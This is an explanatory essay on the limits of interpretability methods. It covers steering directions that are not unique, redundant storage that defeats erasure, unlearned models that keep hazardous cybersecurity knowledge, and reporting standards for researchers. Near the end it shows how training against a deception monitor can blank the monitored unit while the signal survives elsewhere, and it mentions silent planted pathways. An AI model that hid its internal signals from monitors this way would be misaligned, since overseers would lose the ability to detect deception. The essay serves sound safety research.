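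Interventions can mislead in the opposite way, by changing the output through a site that the network doesn't normally use. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained a direction at the last word of "I heard the doctor use the word vaccination and I felt very", in layer 12 of Qwen2.5-0.5B. Swapping the component along this direction produced about half of the total effect of changing the input, but patching the whole state there had no detectable effect. Freezing attention removed only 12% of the direction's effect, so a check for altered attention would have missed most of it. The direction gives some control over the answer, but there is no evidence that the model normally carries the sentiment through this site.

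Safety researchers often use the average difference between two sets of states instead of a learned direction. If all the differences between source and base states lie along one line, swapping along the average difference is the same as patching the whole state, so it can't exaggerate the effect.

Harmful and harmless requests differ in many other ways, though, so this result doesn't establish where a model computes refusal. Tanyel and Ayvaz also tested swaps in models without instruction tuning, while safety researchers usually steer or delete a direction in a chat model. Even if a refusal direction is part of the model's own mechanism, it may not be the only one, since Wollschläger and colleagues found several that work largely independently.

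### Removal with two copies

Suppose that a network stores a number x between 0 and 10 in two units, so its state is (x, x), and outputs the larger of the two. To erase a direction, we subtract the state's projection onto it. Here are the results for x = 6, both for familiar inputs and for a new kind of input that reaches only unit 2:

| Erased direction | State, familiar input | Output | State, new input | Output |
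|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (6, 6) | 6 | (0, 6) | 6 |
| Unit 1 | (0, 6) | 6 | (0, 6) | 6 |
| Unit 2 | (6, 0) | 6 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 0) | 0 | (−3, 3) | 3 |
| Both units | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |

Erasing either unit alone changes nothing on familiar inputs. A researcher who tested them one at a time might conclude that the network uses neither, although together they determine the output.

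Interchange interventions can miss the second copy too. Changing x from 2 to 8 along unit 1 gives the state (8, 2) and the output 8, as the algorithm predicts, so unit 1 passes every test if all the tested pairs raise x. But changing x from 8 to 2 along unit 1 gives (2, 8), and the output stays at 8 instead of falling to 2. If the tests include both pairs that raise x and pairs that lower it, only the direction (1, 1)/√2 passes them all, because it moves both copies together.

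Erasing (1, 1)/√2 removes x on familiar inputs, but half of x remains when a new input reaches only unit 2. The researcher would have to erase both units and know that no others carry x.

Trained models also store information redundantly. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) finds that language models recall facts through several paths. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

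### Claims that a model has forgotten

Unlearning methods train a model to forget hazardous knowledge. Shone and Dunlap examined publicly available models that other researchers had trained to forget cybersecurity knowledge and concluded that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

*Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (新智元, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study, reports that some unlearned models scored close to 25%, the same as guessing, when they had to choose a letter from A to D. Shone and Dunlap then compared the probabilities that the models gave to the text of each answer. 14 of the 23 unlearned models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions that the original models had answered correctly.

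In some models, the knowledge seems to survive until shortly before the output. Four of the methods greatly increased the activity of neurons that are active on all kinds of text, which pushed the right answer down in the last layers. In models trained with two other methods, deleting a single direction raised the share of right answers ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. This is only a control result, but it is enough to refute a claim that the knowledge was removed. A failed attempt to recover the knowledge would not have proved removal, because it would have ruled out only one way of recovering it.

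Other studies reached similar conclusions without looking inside the models. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes models that appeared to have forgotten information on standard tests but produced it when researchers changed the questions or used strategic prompts. According to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026), the researchers recovered the facts in up to 84.3% of tests. In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the facts the models were supposed to have forgotten. 新智元 reports that accuracy on other facts, which the models could not infer from the first set, returned to 88% of its original level.

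Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that an edit meant to remove a harmful behaviour could fail in a similar way. An edit trained to suppress the behaviour may do so by a route that the network doesn't normally use, and leave the normal route intact. It would be even harder to verify that a model has lost a motive, because there is no set of questions with known answers to test it on.

### Guarantees

A guarantee that a model follows some algorithm would have to cover every input, including any an attacker might choose. The training objective behind DAS comes with a formal guarantee that the network implements the algorithm if the loss is exactly zero. A cross-entropy loss of zero would require complete certainty in the right answer after every swap, which trained models don't reach. Even then, the guarantee would cover only the swaps included in training.

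More testing helps only slowly. If 1,000 randomly chosen swaps all succeed, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, but only for swaps chosen in the same way. The pathways that Liu and Chen planted in GPT-2 and other models were silent on every prompt in their benchmark, so ordinary runs on those prompts would never have revealed them. A guarantee would also have to rule out rival algorithms, and even a network with six hidden neurons had thousands of candidate explanations.

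Two leading interpretability teams have shifted away from research that might eventually provide such guarantees. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's team used to focus mainly on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, and now gives more weight to work that could improve safety within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress empirically.

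### Can equivalent explanations support claims about mechanism?

Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that the non-uniqueness of steering vectors affects every method that intervenes on a model and checks claims about its representations only by its behaviour. If two explanations predict the same behaviour in every test, no number of these tests can favour one over the other. A researcher who reports one of them as the model's mechanism is making a choice the evidence doesn't support.

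The argument is sound, but it applies only to claims on which the equivalent explanations disagree. If something is true of every subspace in the solution set, the test supports it even without singling out one subspace. In the AND network, every direction in the plane that passes all 16 swaps lies within 24 degrees of neuron 1's axis. We can't say exactly which direction carries x₁, only that it depends mostly on neuron 1. In the three-unit network, some directions with perfect scores are orthogonal to each other, so a perfect score supports hardly any claim about location. A test therefore establishes less about a mechanism when the solutions are more widely spread.

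Researchers can also examine more than the final output, for example by following a signal through later layers. Venkatesh and Kurapath themselves call for structural constraints in addition to behavioural tests. Their argument is a good reason to demand such evidence for claims about mechanism, but not to stop making those claims.

### Are prediction and control enough?

The opposing view is that safety work doesn't need to identify a single correct mechanism. A probe that reliably catches cyberattacks is useful whatever signal it detects, and several probes can be better than one. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, recommends testing interpretability on tasks in today's models that stand in for important safety problems, and praises Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

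Employers choose applicants by psychological test scores despite factor score indeterminacy, because they can check the predictions against how well people later do the job. Developers can check probes for harmful requests in much the same way, by labeling the requests and counting the probes' mistakes.

Deception monitors are harder to check, because developers may never learn whether a model that seemed honest really was. Training a model against a monitor can also make the monitor less informative. In the two-copy network, suppose a monitor reads x from unit 1 and developers train the network to lower the monitor's score. Training can set unit 1 to zero and leave the state at (0, x), so the monitor reads zero while the network still outputs x. A second monitor on unit 2 would reveal this, as long as the developers had kept it out of training. This is a practical reason to look for several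 solutions rather than stop at the first.

Some safety questions are also about mechanism. Lindsey notes that investigations of unwanted behaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Two readouts that agree on 99% of inputs could disagree about the one incident under investigation, and investigators couldn't use average accuracy to decide which to believe. Prediction and control are enough for many uses of probes and steering, but not for explaining a particular incident or establishing that a capability is gone.

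### What should researchers report?

Anyone who reports a learned subspace should say how many times they ran the search and give the results of every run. If a search ends at a rarer solution one time in five, three runs would miss it 51% of the time and ten runs 11% of the time. Runs with different seeds may still agree only because the loss favours one solution. It is therefore worth repeating the search with another loss, or with a penalty for resembling the first result, to see how far apart the working subspaces can be.

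Researchers should report the angles between solutions along with the solutions' scores. For higher-rank subspaces, they should report all the principal angles, because an average could hide that two subspaces share one important direction and little else. They should also compare these angles with those between random subspaces of the same size.

Researchers evaluating a monitor should also report how often the different solutions lead to different decisions on new inputs. Overall agreement can be misleading when harmful cases are rare. If 0.5% of conversations are harmful, two probes could agree on 99.5% of all conversations and disagree on every harmful one. Researchers should therefore report agreement separately for harmful cases and for kinds of input that were missing from training, such as long prompts or attempts at evasion.

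When researchers make a claim about location, they should report the learned effect next to the effect of whole-state patching at the same site. The check Tanyel and Ayvaz propose requires at most five patched runs per test pair and no further training. They warn that passing it doesn't show that an explanation is complete or that a model is safe.

Researchers who claim to have removed knowledge from a model should describe how they tried to recover it, so that readers can judge how thorough the attempts were. These attempts should include different question formats, fine-tuning on related facts, and new searches that exclude the erased subspace.

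The claim "the model represents deception along this direction" might be more useful if it included this information, as in this invented example: "Ten searches in layer 20 found directions within 15 degrees of each other. Their readouts disagreed on 2% of new prompts but on 30% of the confirmed deceptive ones, and swapping along them had 1.4 times the effect of patching the whole state." A reader who saw these results would know not to rely on any one of the directions to detect deception.
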